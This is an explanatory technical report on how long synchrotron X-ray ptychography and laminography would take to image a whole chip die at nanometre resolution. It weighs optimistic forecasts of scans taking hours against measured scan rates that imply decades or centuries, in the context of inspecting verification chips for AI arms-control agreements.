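# How Long It Takes to X-Ray a Whole Chip, and Whether Every Verification Chip Could Be Checked

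## What a whole-die X-ray scan has to record

A computer chip is a flat piece of silicon, called a die, with transistors on one face and layers of metal wiring above them that connect the transistors into circuits. X-rays can pass through all of it if the silicon is thin enough. A synchrotron is a ring-shaped electron accelerator that produces very intense X-ray beams. Researchers can use the way such a beam scatters to map the wiring in three dimensions without grinding the layers away. A group at the Paul Scherrer Institut in Switzerland mapped a piece of an ordinary Intel processor this way in 2017. The group's maps at that level of detail have so far covered only a tiny fraction of a die.

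The method matters for AI arms control because it could be used to check verification chips, which states rely on to confirm that others are complying with an agreement. For example, one state might hand another a chip meant to report truthfully on what the first state's data centres compute. The second state would want to know that nobody had added anything to the circuits. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several layers of checks on large AI projects, some of which depend on hardware like this, either built into AI chips or attached to them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the most specific design, a "guarantee processor" that sits with an AI chip, monitors its work and signs a certificate if the work follows agreed rules. They would publish the design and compare it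 with physical scans of randomly selected chips. The other proposals would also check only a sample. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests close testing of about one device in a thousand, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) refers to a small number.

The inspectors fear a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip's circuits that can be very small. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) swapped standard cells (the ready-made logic blocks from which designers assemble a chip) for nearly identical ones, which gave an open-source processor a backdoor that raises an attacker's privileges. Tests that feed in inputs and check the outputs tend to miss trojans, because a trojan can stay inactive until it is triggered and nobody can try every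 possible sequence of inputs. Inspectors therefore have to look at the chip's structure itself.

The established way to inspect a chip is to strip off its layers one by one and photograph each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so only a sample can be checked. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry can make a second set of masks and put a trojan into only part of a batch, so finding a few chips clean does not clear the rest. Laboratory X-ray scanners leave the chip whole, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial ones at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The finest wires are far smaller than that, which is why there is interest in using synchrotrons.

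There is some evidence that the comparison itself works. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020), in *Chip Scan*, X-rayed one wiring layer of a 16-nanometre-generation chip and confirmed that its connections matched the design file. They then planted a false pattern in the file, and their software found the mismatch. Because the area was small and they planted the error themselves, the test is weak evidence of how the software would cope with a careful adversary.

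Even a perfect match shows only that the factory built the claimed layout. Someone still has to check that the layout contains only what its designer claims, as Baker and colleagues point out. An attacker could also alter the doping, the impurity atoms that set how silicon conducts, and Dorschel and colleagues note that such changes may not show in an ordinary image. The Swiss microscope might detect dopants by their X-ray fluorescence, but that would be an extra measurement. A complete map of the wiring might tell some of the look-alike cells apart. Dorschel and colleagues worked from electron-microscope images of the chip's back, which show contacts and insulating trenches but little of the wiring above.

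### The die

Dies range from a few square millimetres up to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. The standard exposure field is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 8.6 square centimetres, according to *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024). The newest machines print half that area. TechSpot reports that many graphics processors and AI accelerators are close to the maximum size. Apple's M1 processor is roughly one square centimetre, according to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022).

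Most of a die's thickness is plain silicon that serves as mechanical support. A standard 300-millimetre wafer is about three-quarters of a millimetre thick, while the wiring occupies only the top few micrometres. The X-rays in the Swiss experiments penetrate about 30 micrometres, so most of the silicon has to be removed before scanning. *Three-dimensional imaging of integrated circuits with macro- to nanoscale zoom* (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2019) describes scanning a chip that measured 2.5 by 2.5 millimetres, with its back polished down to 20 micrometres. The technique leaves the circuits intact, and the literature calls it non-destructive, but the chip loses its package and nearly all of its substrate. A state that hopes to install the chip after inspecting it would need to know whether it still works.

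A modern processor has more than 15 layers of metal wiring, connected by short vertical plugs called vias. The layers nearest the transistors are a few tens of nanometres thick, and their wires can run only tens of nanometres apart. The wires get wider and sparser toward the top layer, which carries the pads that connect the chip to its package. A coarse scan would detect a rerouted power line near the top but miss a swapped logic cell at the bottom, so the lowest layers determine the resolution needed for the whole scan.

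### Ptychography

X-ray lenses that focus well enough to form an image at this scale are hard to make. Ptychography avoids the need for them by computing the image from diffraction patterns.

An X-ray lens or mirror confines the beam to a small spot on the chip but forms no image. The light has to be coherent, meaning that its waves are orderly enough to interfere in a stable pattern. Only part of a synchrotron's output qualifies, and the number of coherent photons per second is called the coherent flux. As the beam passes through the chip, the metal bends the waves, and a detector several metres behind records the resulting pattern of light and dark as one frame. The stage then moves the chip by less than the width of the spot, so that the next frame overlaps the last, and repeats this until the whole area is covered.

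The detector records only brightness. It loses the phase of the waves, their relative timing, and without the phase no one can simply run the light backwards to the chip. The overlap is what makes the problem solvable. If O is the chip's effect on the wave at each point, P the shape of the illuminating spot and r_j its j-th position, then the brightness in frame j is

I_j = |F[P(r − r_j) · O(r)]|²

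where F is the Fourier transform, which turns the wave leaving the chip into the wave arriving at the detector. A computer starts from a guess for O and P, calculates the frames they would produce, compares these with the real ones, corrects the guess and repeats. Because each patch of chip appears in several frames under different illumination, only one picture (apart from trivial ambiguities) normally fits them all. In the data set of Kang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits*, each projection took 1,000 rounds of this.

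The resolution can be much finer than the spot. Paul Scherrer Institut's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* lists the limits on it: the range of scattering angles the detector catches, the signal-to-noise ratio, and how accurately the stage's position is known. *State-of-the-Art High-Resolution 3D X-ray Microscopy* (Holler, Guizar-Sicairos and Raabe, 2021) describes an early two-dimensional scan in which a spot 10 micrometres wide moved in steps of about 3.5 micrometres over an area of 500 by 290 micrometres. The scan took almost 12,000 frames and 70 minutes. It resolved details of 40 nanometres, measured by the field's usual convention as half the period of the finest visible pattern.

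Ptychography can resolve even finer detail. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometres at HEPS, a new Chinese synchrotron, though on a flat test chart. For chips, imaging a large enough area in three dimensions is harder than reaching a fine resolution.

### Laminography

A scan from one direction produces a projection in which all the wiring layers overlap, like the pages in an X-ray of a closed book. Separating the layers requires projections from many directions. Ordinary tomography, the method used in hospital scanners, rotates the object about an axis at right angles to the beam. This works well for a pillar, so the Swiss group began its 2017 study by cutting a cylinder 10 micrometres wide out of the processor.

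A whole die cannot turn that way because the beam's path through it would become too long. At an angle α from face-on, the beam crosses a thickness of t/cos α, where t is the thickness of the die. At 80 degrees the path is almost six times as long as it is face-on, and edge-on it runs through millimetres of silicon. In laminography, the chip rotates about the axis perpendicular to its surface, and that axis stays at a fixed angle to the beam, so the path length is the same from every direction.

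*LamNI* (Holler, Odstrčil and colleagues, 2020) describes an instrument built for this purpose, which uses an angle of 61 degrees. That tilt multiplies the beam's path through the silicon by 1/cos 61°, or 2.06, so 20 micrometres become 41. If the 30-micrometre penetration depth is, as usual, the distance over which a beam falls to 37 per cent of its intensity, about a quarter of the photons get through the silicon.

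Because the beam never crosses the chip edge-on, the data lack a cone-shaped set of the spatial frequencies that make up a three-dimensional image. Software fills in the missing frequencies using assumptions, for instance that the chip contains only a few materials with sharp boundaries between them. Holler and colleagues compared the result with tomography of the same region and found that vertical resolution was still worse than horizontal, which makes it harder to tell one layer from the next. Even so, they could follow all the layers and connections in their 16-nanometre chip, at an estimated resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

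According to Kang and colleagues, the number of projections a scan needs depends on the sample's thickness, the resolution and the laminography angle, but not on the chip's width. Their scan used 2,000 projections, one every 0.18 degrees, and the finest Swiss scan used 2,872. A die with a thousand times the area needs about the same number of projections, but each is a thousand times larger, so the work grows in proportion to area.

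### What sets the scan time

Six quantities determine how long it takes to image a whole die. The first is the number of photons needed to show details of a given size, which rises steeply as the details shrink. The second is the rate at which the beamline (the experimental station with its optics, stage and detector) supplies coherent photons. The third is the number of frames the detector must record, which depends on the area, the step size and the number of projections. The fourth is the detector's maximum speed in frames per second. The fifth is overhead, which is the time spent moving the stage, letting it settle, rotating, aligning and changing samples. The sixth is the time a computer needs to turn the frames into a picture.

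Whether these times add up or overlap depends on how the instrument runs. If the stage moves continuously while the detector records, the photon supply and the detector work at the same time, and the slower of the two determines the scan time. If the stage stops for every frame, the settling time adds to each exposure. Computing adds to the total if it waits until the scan is over, but not if it keeps up with the scan.

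In their Swiss scan, Holler and colleagues spent 67 seconds on each projection of 485 frames, or 0.138 seconds a frame. Their *LamNI* reports that the stage needs just under 0.04 seconds to settle after a typical step, and Kang and colleagues used exposures of 0.1 seconds on the same instrument. Together, these times add up to almost exactly 0.138 seconds. If that explains the frame time, an infinitely bright beam would have made the scan less than four times faster, because the stage would still have had to stop and settle 485 times per projection.

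Moving the stage continuously removes that delay. According to *LamNI*, however, it also lowers the image quality for a given X-ray dose unless the chip moves less than one resolution element per frame, which requires the detector and computers to run far faster.

Large areas add a second overhead, the time spent moving and rotating the chip. The fine scanner in the Swiss instrument reaches only 100 by 100 micrometres, and coarser motors shift the chip between patches. One square centimetre holds 10,000 such patches. With 2,872 projections, that makes almost 29 million combinations of patch and angle, and each needs a coarse move or a rotation. At one second each, those moves alone would take 8,000 hours. The coarse motors also stop at 12 by 12 millimetres, so an AI accelerator at the lithography limit would not fit in the scan range.

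Published times can leave some of this out. Kang and colleagues report 11.1 hours for acquiring their data, but 2,000 projections of about 200 frames, at 0.1 seconds per frame, take 11.1 hours of exposure alone, so the figure apparently excludes stage movement. They add 4.27 hours of computing for a total of 15.4 hours, which is the right calculation when the steps run one after the other, but they give that computing time for a reconstructed block only 4.36 micrometres wide.

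### Two reference dies and a common unit

Scans differ in area and resolution, but scan time at a given resolution is proportional to area, so rates are compared here in hours per square centimetre at a stated resolution. A rate is measured if someone ran a scan at that resolution, even over a small region, and the rate is just the scan's time divided by its area. It is extrapolated if it scales a real scan to another resolution, flux or speed, and a forecast if it relies on equipment that nobody has yet run in that way. The 70-minute two-dimensional scan has a measured rate of about 800 hours per square centimetre at 40 nanometres for a single projection.

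Two hypothetical dies cover most cases of interest. Die A covers 1 square centimetre and needs a resolution of about 20 nanometres, close to what the Swiss group achieved on its 16-nanometre chip. Die B covers 4 square millimetres and comes from an older process with coarser wiring, for which 50 nanometres is enough. A resolution element is a cube whose side equals the resolution. The counts for both dies assume a depth of 8 micrometres, based on the Swiss reconstruction, which was 7.8 micrometres deep. An older process may well have a thinner stack, which would reduce the number of resolution elements in die B proportionally.

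| | Die A | Die B |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 1 cm² | 0.04 cm² |
| Resolution | 20 nm | 50 nm |
| Depth of wiring | 8 µm | 8 µm |
| Elements along one side | 500,000 | 40,000 |
| Elements in depth | 400 | 160 |
| Resolution elements in total | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |

Die A holds about 390 times as many elements as die B, a factor of 25 from its larger area and almost 16 from the finer resolution. Images also need voxels somewhat smaller than the resolution. At the Swiss group's voxel size of 13 nanometres, die A would contain about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ voxels, compared with 8.7 × 10⁹ in the group's finest scan. At the frame spacing of that scan, covering die A from every angle would take on the order of 50 billion frames.

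Some chips could be harder to scan than Die A. Levi and Aeppli expect that the wiring of the most advanced chips will require a resolution below 10 nanometres, and going from 20 to 10 nanometres multiplies the number of elements by eight. Die B is closer to the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe, which they argue can be smaller and simpler than the AI chip it monitors. But they would also like it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and that much computing power takes up more silicon on an older process. A real verification chip could easily fall between Die A and Die B.

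The three-dimensional scan by Kang and colleagues covered 26.2 by 38.2 micrometres with 27-nanometre voxels, slightly coarser than die A requires. At the scan's measured rate, a square centimetre would take 1.1 million hours, counting only exposure time.

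## The case that whole dies can be scanned in hours

At 1.1 million hours per square centimetre, scanning a single die would take a beamline about 125 years. Yet in 2022 Levi and Aeppli, two of the scientists who developed the method, wrote that they expected to map entire chips "within hours". USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) announced a record resolution of 4 nanometres. In it, Levi said that with more X-ray flux and a few other upgrades, he saw "no real barrier" to selling three-dimensional chip imaging as a service, at resolutions below one nanometre.

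Scanning a whole die in hours is more plausible than the measured rate suggests. That rate comes from one instrument, whose stage stops for every frame, at an older-generation synchrotron. The physical minimum is much shorter. It is the time a beam needs to deliver enough photons to make the smallest wires visible. Any time beyond that is due to engineering, which can be improved. The best argument for fast scans therefore starts with how many photons a scan needs.

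### How many photons it takes to see a wire

Photons arrive at random. If an average of n photons reach one element of an image, the actual count varies by about √n from one exposure to the next, and a wire shows up only if it changes the count by clearly more than that. Du and Jacobsen (2020), in *Relative merits and limiting factors for x-ray and electron microscopy*, turn this into a formula. Let I_f be the brightness of the element when it contains a feature, and I_b its brightness when it contains only background, both as fractions of the incoming beam. The signal is the difference between the two counts, n|I_f − I_b|. The two counts fluctuate independently, so the noise is √(n(I_f + I_b)). Studies of human vision suggest that people reliably pick out a feature when the signal is five times the noise. Setting the ratio to 5 and solving for n gives

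n = 25 (I_f + I_b) / |I_f − I_b|²

The number of photons needed rises with the inverse square of the contrast, so a wire with half the contrast needs four times as many.

Deng, Hong and colleagues (2017) applied the same model to chips in *Nanoscale x-ray imaging of circuit features without wafer etching*. An apparent misprint in the first equation of their accepted manuscript turns the fraction upside down, putting the contrast on top, which would mean that fainter wires need fewer photons. The next two equations have the contrast underneath, and the paper's numbers only make sense that way. Copper delays X-rays differently from silicon, and they give the resulting phase difference as 0.029 radians for 50 nanometres of copper, using photons of 10 kiloelectronvolts (keV). For 20 nanometres, it would be 0.0116 radians. A small phase difference φ can produce a change in brightness of about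 2φ, which reduces the formula to n ≈ 25/(2φ²). That gives 93,000 photons for 20 nanometres of copper, whereas the inverted formula would give less than a hundredth of a photon.

Their own estimate is 840,000 photons for each 20-nanometre copper feature. The beam also has to get through 240 micrometres of silicon and 2 micrometres of copper, and absorption in that material raises the number of photons needed by a factor of nine.

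They then tried it at the Advanced Photon Source, a synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The first chip was from the 65-nanometre generation and had eight copper layers. They imaged it through its full 300 micrometres of silicon, found stripes that they attributed partly to scratches on the back, polished it down to 240 micrometres and imaged it again. The exposure was 2,600 photons per square nanometre, or 1.04 million per 20-nanometre element, which is slightly more than the model requires. On a second chip, a memory chip, the sharpest edges suggested a resolution of about 11 nanometres. The group did not have enough beam time for the standard check, which compares two independent images of the same spot, and claimed only that the resolution was better than 20 nanometres. These results support the photon count well, but only for flat images taken from one direction.

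Leaving the silicon thick also helps with verification. A chip that keeps most of its substrate is sturdier and sheds heat better, so inspectors have a better chance of running electrical tests on it afterwards. But the chip was viewed face-on in the experiment. Tilting it to the 61 degrees used in the Swiss instrument would double the beam's path through the chip, which at the same photon energy would raise the requirement by another factor of about ten.

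Die A has 500,000 × 500,000 elements on its face, or 2.5 × 10¹¹. At 840,000 photons each, scanning it takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ photons. Thinning the silicon would reduce this by a factor of nine at most.

### Why depth costs no extra photons

That total includes only the elements on the die's face, not the 400 elements of depth beneath each one or the thousands of projections that a three-dimensional image requires. The dose fractionation theorem, which Hegerl and Hoppe proved for electron microscopy in 1976, justifies these omissions. Under the theorem, a three-dimensional image needs only as many photons in total as one two-dimensional image of the same resolution and statistical quality.

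A photon crosses every layer on its way through the chip, so it carries a little information about each of them. The reconstruction computes each voxel by adding up its contributions from all the projections, and the noise averages out much as it would if all the photons had gone into a single view. The finest Swiss scan used 2,872 projections. Spread over that many, 840,000 photons per element come to about 290 per projection, and the signal-to-noise ratio in each projection is about 0.09, compared with 5 for a single view that gets all the photons. That is too low to find the wire in any one projection, but the wire is visible when the projections are added together.

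The theorem was controversial at first, according to Du and Jacobsen, but it has since held up in simulations and in practice. Electron microscopists now routinely combine thousands of very noisy pictures of identical molecules into one sharp structure. *An assessment of the resolution limitation due to radiation-damage* cites simulations that extend the theorem to strongly absorbing objects and to data with a missing range of angles, as in laminography. Using the theorem requires software to align the faint projections correctly. Aligning them to within 20 nanometres is much harder across a whole centimetre than across the 40 micrometres of the Swiss scan.

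### The fourth-power law

Finer resolution requires more photons for two reasons. If each resolution element is a cube of copper with side d, halving d halves the phase shift, so each element needs four times as many photons. Each square centimetre also contains four times as many elements. The number of photons per unit area therefore grows as 1/d⁴, and with a constant beam, so does the scan time.

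Howells and colleagues reach the same result from the scattering strength of a single voxel. The number of photons that must fall on each unit of area is

N = P / (r_e² λ² |ρ|² d⁴)

where P is the number of scattered photons the detector has to catch (25 for the usual threshold), r_e is a constant known as the classical electron radius, λ is the wavelength and ρ is the voxel's electron density, or its difference from the surroundings. The λ² favours longer wavelengths, which scatter more strongly but penetrate less.

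Because of the exponent, going from 20 to 10 nanometres takes 16 times as many photons, and going from 20 to 1 nanometre takes 160,000 times as many. Even 1 nanometre is still short of the service Levi has in mind. Relaxing the resolution from 20 to 50 nanometres cuts the number of photons by a factor of 39. Die B benefits from this and from its smaller area, so it needs only about 2 × 10¹⁴ photons, a thousandth of die A's total.

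Experiments support the law fairly well. Howells and colleagues exposed samples for progressively longer times and noted how far out the scattered signal rose above the detector's noise. Most of their samples, including freeze-dried yeast, followed the fourth power closely, but some data gave exponents as low as 3.1.

Chips might also depart from the fourth-power law, since wires are not cubes. A wiring layer has a fixed thickness, so someone who wanted only sharper outlines within that layer would see the same phase shift at any resolution, and the exponent would drop to 2. Deng and colleagues scaled this way when they calculated that their exposure should resolve 18 nanometres. The fourth power gives 19, which is nearly the same because the range is so short. An inspector who has to tell apart thin layers in a stack also needs finer resolution in depth, so the fourth power is the safer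 assumption.

### A minute per square millimetre

Converting the number of photons needed into hours requires knowing the beam's flux. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* (2021) combines the photon model with the beams expected at two American synchrotrons, the Advanced Photon Source and the Advanced Light Source, after their upgrades. The paper is mainly about mapping every connection in a mouse brain, but it also works through an example of copper features in silicon and mentions the search for hardware trojans as a reason to image whole chips.

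The scan time depends on the source's coherent flux, which is its brightness multiplied by the square of the wavelength. Dividing the photons needed per element by this flux gives the time per element, and multiplying by the number of elements across the die's face gives the total. The photon energy has to suit the die's thickness, because low-energy photons do not get through, while high-energy photons give less contrast and a lower coherent flux. The calculation uses the energy that gives the shortest time while keeping the radiation dose below 10⁹ gray (joules absorbed per kilogram). The paper rejects X-ray lasers, despite their even higher average brightness, because a single pulse can destroy the spot it hits.

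At 20 nanometres, a millimetre-sized specimen of copper in silicon would take about a minute to scan. This hypothetical specimen is a cylinder as tall as it is wide, so the beam has to cross more silicon than in a real die. Die A has a hundred times the area and would take about 100 minutes, which gives a forecast of 1.7 hours per square centimetre. By the fourth-power law, die B would take about six seconds.

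To deliver die A's 2.1 × 10¹⁷ photons in 100 minutes, the beam must put 3.5 × 10¹³ coherent photons on the chip every second. Deng and colleagues recorded one frame every 30 milliseconds while the chip moved 70 nanometres. If their scan lines were also 70 nanometres apart, their beam delivered about 4 × 10⁸ photons per second, and they would have needed 170,000 hours to scan a square centimetre. Scanning die A in 100 minutes therefore requires a beam roughly 80,000 times stronger than theirs.

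The estimate also leaves out much, as *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* acknowledges. It allows no dead time for the stage to settle, rotate or change samples, and it assumes a perfectly efficient imaging system. The fluxes are design values for machines that had not yet been upgraded, and at each energy they come from whichever planned magnet array would be brightest. Detectors would need to record about a million 256-by-256-pixel frames per second. The total excludes computing.

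The paper estimates losses in the optics more roughly, by assuming that they cancel out the gain from using a wider band of the spectrum. Physicists conventionally quote coherent flux for a band 0.1 per cent wide. The source emits a band closer to 1 per cent wide, so using all of it would give ten times as many photons, but the four mirrors between source and chip might pass only a tenth of them. Most beamlines, however, filter the beam with crystals that pass a band only about 0.01 per cent wide. With such crystals and the same mirrors, the flux would be a hundred times lower than the paper assumes, and die A would take about 170 hours, or a week, to scan. Avoiding that requires wide-band mirrors and software that can reconstruct sharp images from a mixture of wavelengths.

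Going by photon counting, a die could be scanned in hours or days even with some slippage, and a week would still be a remarkable result. But photon counting gives only a lower limit on scan time, whereas the chip-scanning group bases its forecasts on scans it has carried out.

### The ten-thousandfold forecasts

The group has planned for a 10,000-fold improvement from early on. In *Ptychographic x-ray tomography of integrated circuits in three dimensions*, a news report on the first Intel images, Holler said that better synchrotrons, experimental stations and detectors could raise the speed by that factor. By 2020, Holler and colleagues, including Levi and Aeppli, expected all of it from flux alone, as the product of three gains. Better magnets, of the kind pioneered at the MAX IV laboratory in Sweden, would make the source 100 times more brilliant. Mirrors that accept a wider band of wavelengths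 would add a factor of 10, and replacing the lenses with focusing mirrors would add another 10. Levi and Aeppli's 2022 article also arrives at 10,000, though it puts the gain from optics at "one or two orders of magnitude", which means the total could be as low as 1,000.

Three forecasts follow from this:

- In 2020, the group expected to scan a chip of 1 square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours. That is 3,000 hours per square centimetre at 50 nanometres, and die B would take five days.
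- In 2022, Levi and Aeppli expected to survey 1 square centimetre at 250 nanometres in under 30 hours.
- Both publications expected to reach 2 nanometres in no more time than the finest scan had taken, over the same small area.

The 2022 forecast is the only figure in Levi and Aeppli's article that comes close to supporting "entire chips within hours", and its resolution is more than ten times too coarse for die A. In the same article, Levi and Aeppli call a full-area scan at the highest resolution impractical and recommend zooming in on areas of interest.

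All three forecasts start from two scans that the group published in 2019. The overview scan covered 300 by 300 micrometres at a resolution of 500 nanometres and took 30 hours. The fine scan covered a circle 40 micrometres wide at a resolution of 19 nanometres and took 60 hours.

The 2020 forecast can be checked against the overview scan. A square millimetre is 11 times the overview's area and would have taken 333 hours to scan at the same resolution. If time grows with the cube of the resolution, going from 500 to 50 nanometres multiplies this by 1,000, and the flux gain divides it by 10,000. That gives 33 hours, close to the published figure. The same calculation gives 27 hours for the 2022 forecast, which also fits. If time grew with the fourth power instead, the results would be 333 and 53 hours.

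The 2-nanometre forecast starts from the fine scan and needs a resolution 9.5 times finer. Under the fourth-power law, that requires a gain of about 8,000 times, just within the expected 10,000. A cube law would require only about 840.

So the forecasts appear to use a cube law for large areas and a fourth-power law for fine detail. The cube law would be right if every voxel took the same time, because the number of voxels in a given volume grows as the cube of the resolution. But smaller voxels scatter less and need more photons. The 2020 paper gives its 50-nanometre and 2-nanometre forecasts in a single sentence and cites Howells and colleagues, whose law is the fourth power, for the scaling.

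The 2-nanometre forecast has other difficulties. Ptychography treats the sample as flat, which works only within a depth of field that shrinks with the square of the resolution. Holler and colleagues say this limited their first experiments to 12 nanometres, and that software to overcome the limit is still in development. Radiation damage is also a concern, because the dose rises with the fourth power too. Based on standard absorption tables, the 2017 exposure at Argonne deposited up to about 10⁸ gray in the copper. At 2 nanometres that would become 10¹², a thousand times the maximum dose given in *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens*. That maximum is based on measurements of polymers, battery particles and silicon films, and copper wires may tolerate more. Holler and colleagues accept that damage could limit the resolution, but they found flat chips more stable than the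 pillars they had cut earlier, and they expect software to correct for small deformations.

### How much depends on the starting scan

The exponent matters less than the starting scan. If the group had based its 2020 forecast on the fine scan, with the same flux gain, the predicted time to scan a square millimetre at 50 nanometres would have been 6 to 15 minutes instead of 30 hours.

The two scans disagree because neither law relates their speeds. Per unit of area, the overview ran about 140 times faster than the fine scan. If photons had limited both, the overview should have run 490,000 times faster under the fourth-power law, or 18,500 times faster under a cube law. Holler and colleagues write that the available flux limited their imaging rate, but that can hardly be true of the overview. Something else, perhaps the stage, limited its speed. In that case a brighter beam would have done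 little to speed it up, and a photon-based law cannot predict how long the same procedure would take at a finer resolution.

The table applies each starting point to the two reference dies. Every entry is a forecast, and the entries based on the 2019 scans assume that a 10,000-fold gain in flux makes the scan 10,000 times faster. Die A's column also gives the rate in hours per square centimetre at 20 nanometres.

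| Starting point | Scaling | Die A (1 cm² at 20 nm) | Die B (4 mm² at 50 nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon count in *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* | Fourth power | 1.7 hours | 6 seconds |
| Fine scan at 19 nm | Fourth power | 380 hours | 23 minutes |
| Fine scan at 19 nm | Cube | 400 hours | 1 hour |
| Overview scan at 500 nm | Cube | 52,000 hours (6 years) | 130 hours |
| Overview scan at 500 nm | Fourth power | 1.3 million hours (150 years) | 1,300 hours |

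For die A, the estimates range from under two hours to 150 years. The last row can be discarded because its rate is slower than the one already measured. The fine scan is the better guide because it imaged a real chip in three dimensions, and at almost the resolution die A needs, so the exponent hardly affects the result. It implies about 400 hours of continuous beam for die A, or between two and three weeks, and an hour or less for die B.

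Those figures assume that scanning speed rises in full proportion to flux. On the instrument that made the fine scan, the stage's stops would probably have limited the speedup to less than fourfold. At that rate, die A would take more than a million hours to scan unless the stage and detector improved as much as the beam.

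## The case that only small regions can be scanned at nanoscale

Nobody has scanned a whole die at close to the resolution its lowest wires require. The largest three-dimensional chip scan with detail finer than 30 nanometres appears to be one from Argonne, which took 12.5 hours and covered 25 by 93 micrometres, or about 1/43,000 of a square centimetre. At that rate, a full square centimetre would take 61 years of continuous scanning. The same calculation for other scans gives between four and 18,000 years, depending largely on the resolution.

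### Measured scans and what they imply

In the table below, the hours per square centimetre are measured rates, each a scan's time divided by its area. The last column is a linear extrapolation that assumes the same scan runs on one patch after another, day and night, until the patches cover a square centimetre. The figures for the 2024 scan come from its speed per unit of volume and assume a layer 5 micrometres deep.

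| Scan | Region | Resolution | Time | Hours per cm² | Time for 1 cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss flat image, 2014 (one projection) | 500 × 290 µm | 41 nm | 70 minutes | 800 | 34 days |
| Swiss pillar from an Intel processor, 2017 | 10 µm wide | 14.6 nm | about 1 day | 31 million | 3,500 years |
| Swiss overview scan, 2019 | 300 × 300 µm | 500 nm | 30 hours | 33,000 | 3.8 years |
| Swiss fine scan, 2019 | circle 40 µm wide | 19 nm | 60 hours | 4.8 million | 545 years |
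| Argonne scan, 2022 | 25 × 93 µm | about 28 nm | 12.5 hours | 530,000 | 61 years |
| Later scan on the Swiss instrument, 2023 | 26 × 38 µm | 27 nm voxels | 11.1 hours (exposure only) | 1.1 million | 125 years |
| Swiss pillar, 2024 | under 5 µm wide | 4 nm | 40 hours | 155 million | 18,000 years |

The scan in the first row is a single projection. Paul Scherrer Institut's *The Eiger self-portrait* puts its speed above 25,000 resolution elements per second, at which a square centimetre would take about a month. Two thousand projections at the same pace would take 1.6 million hours, or about 180 years. Each could use fewer photons, since they would be combined afterwards, but shorter exposures would not reduce the time spent moving the stage. Argonne later made a larger flat image of a chip, described in *High-speed and large field-of-view imaging via X-ray fly-scan ptychography*. It shows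 features of about 38 nanometres and covers more than 550 by 600 micrometres, which is only about a three-hundredth of a square centimetre. The researchers had to stitch it together from small regions.

The 545 years come from the Swiss fine scan, the one closest to what die A needs. Published times for that scan differ somewhat. Levi and Aeppli give 60 hours, while the supplement by Holler and colleagues lists 2,872 projections at 67 seconds each, or about 53 hours. The group's 2021 review in Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a trade magazine, gives two days, which would reduce the extrapolation to 436 years. According to the review, only the available measurement time limited the size of the region, so the microscope could have scanned a larger one, but the scan would have taken longer.

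The Argonne scan is faster because its stage keeps moving while the detector records. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes scanning a 16-nanometre-generation chip from 349 angles at 500 frames per second. Each angle needed about 60,000 frames, which took 120 seconds to record, and 129 seconds in total. Most of the overhead had therefore already been eliminated, but scanning a square centimetre would still take 61 years.

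Their resolution was also probably too coarse for die A. The finished image has 14-nanometre voxels, but the group used a neural network to double the sampling of the projections, which suggests the measured pixels were about 28 nanometres wide. If photons limited the scan, the 61 years at 28 nanometres would become about 230 years at 20 nanometres under the fourth-power law.

### The 4-nanometre scan

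The 4-nanometre resolution record, set in 2024, implies the longest scan time. Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institut used an ion beam to cut a pillar less than 5 micrometres wide from a commercial chip, then scanned it. Data collection took 40 hours, according to Physics Today (2024). The team reports a speed of 14,000 resolution elements per second.

A layer 5 micrometres deep and 1 square centimetre in area has a volume of 5 × 10⁸ cubic micrometres. One element 4 nanometres on a side takes up 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ cubic micrometres, so the layer contains 7.8 × 10¹⁵ of them. At 14,000 per second, scanning them takes

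7.8 × 10¹⁵ / 14,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10¹¹ seconds

or about 155 million hours, which is close to 18,000 years. Dividing the 40 hours by the pillar's cross-section gives at least 23,000 years. The two agree reasonably well, considering that the pillar was probably taller than 5 micrometres.

The team describes this speed as a 170-fold improvement, which it attributes to burst ptychography. For years the group had been stuck at a resolution not much better than 15 nanometres. According to Paul Scherrer Institut's *New X-ray world record*, the diffraction patterns became sharper when the researchers shortened the exposures, which showed them that a wobbling beam had been limiting the resolution. In a 2023 conference abstract, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues put the instabilities at 20 nanometres, five times the detail they were trying to see. A long exposure blurs together the patterns from all the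 beam's positions, so extra photons do little for the finest detail. Shortening the exposure keeps the pattern sharp but leaves it too faint to use.

They solved this by using a faster detector to take many exposures of a few milliseconds each at every scan position. Software then works out where the beam was during each exposure and adds up the exposures taken with the beam in the same place. The sum is bright and sharp, so photons that used to blur the image now help to resolve fine detail.

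The factor of 170 does not apply to the other scans in the table. It implies a baseline of about 80 elements per second (14,000 divided by 170), presumably from an earlier scan that had reached 7 nanometres in a small volume. Dividing the 2019 fine scan's volume by its time gives about 6,700 elements per second, nearly half the 2024 rate, though each of its elements was much larger. Burst ptychography also needs many frames where an ordinary scan needs one, which is a disadvantage for covering large areas.

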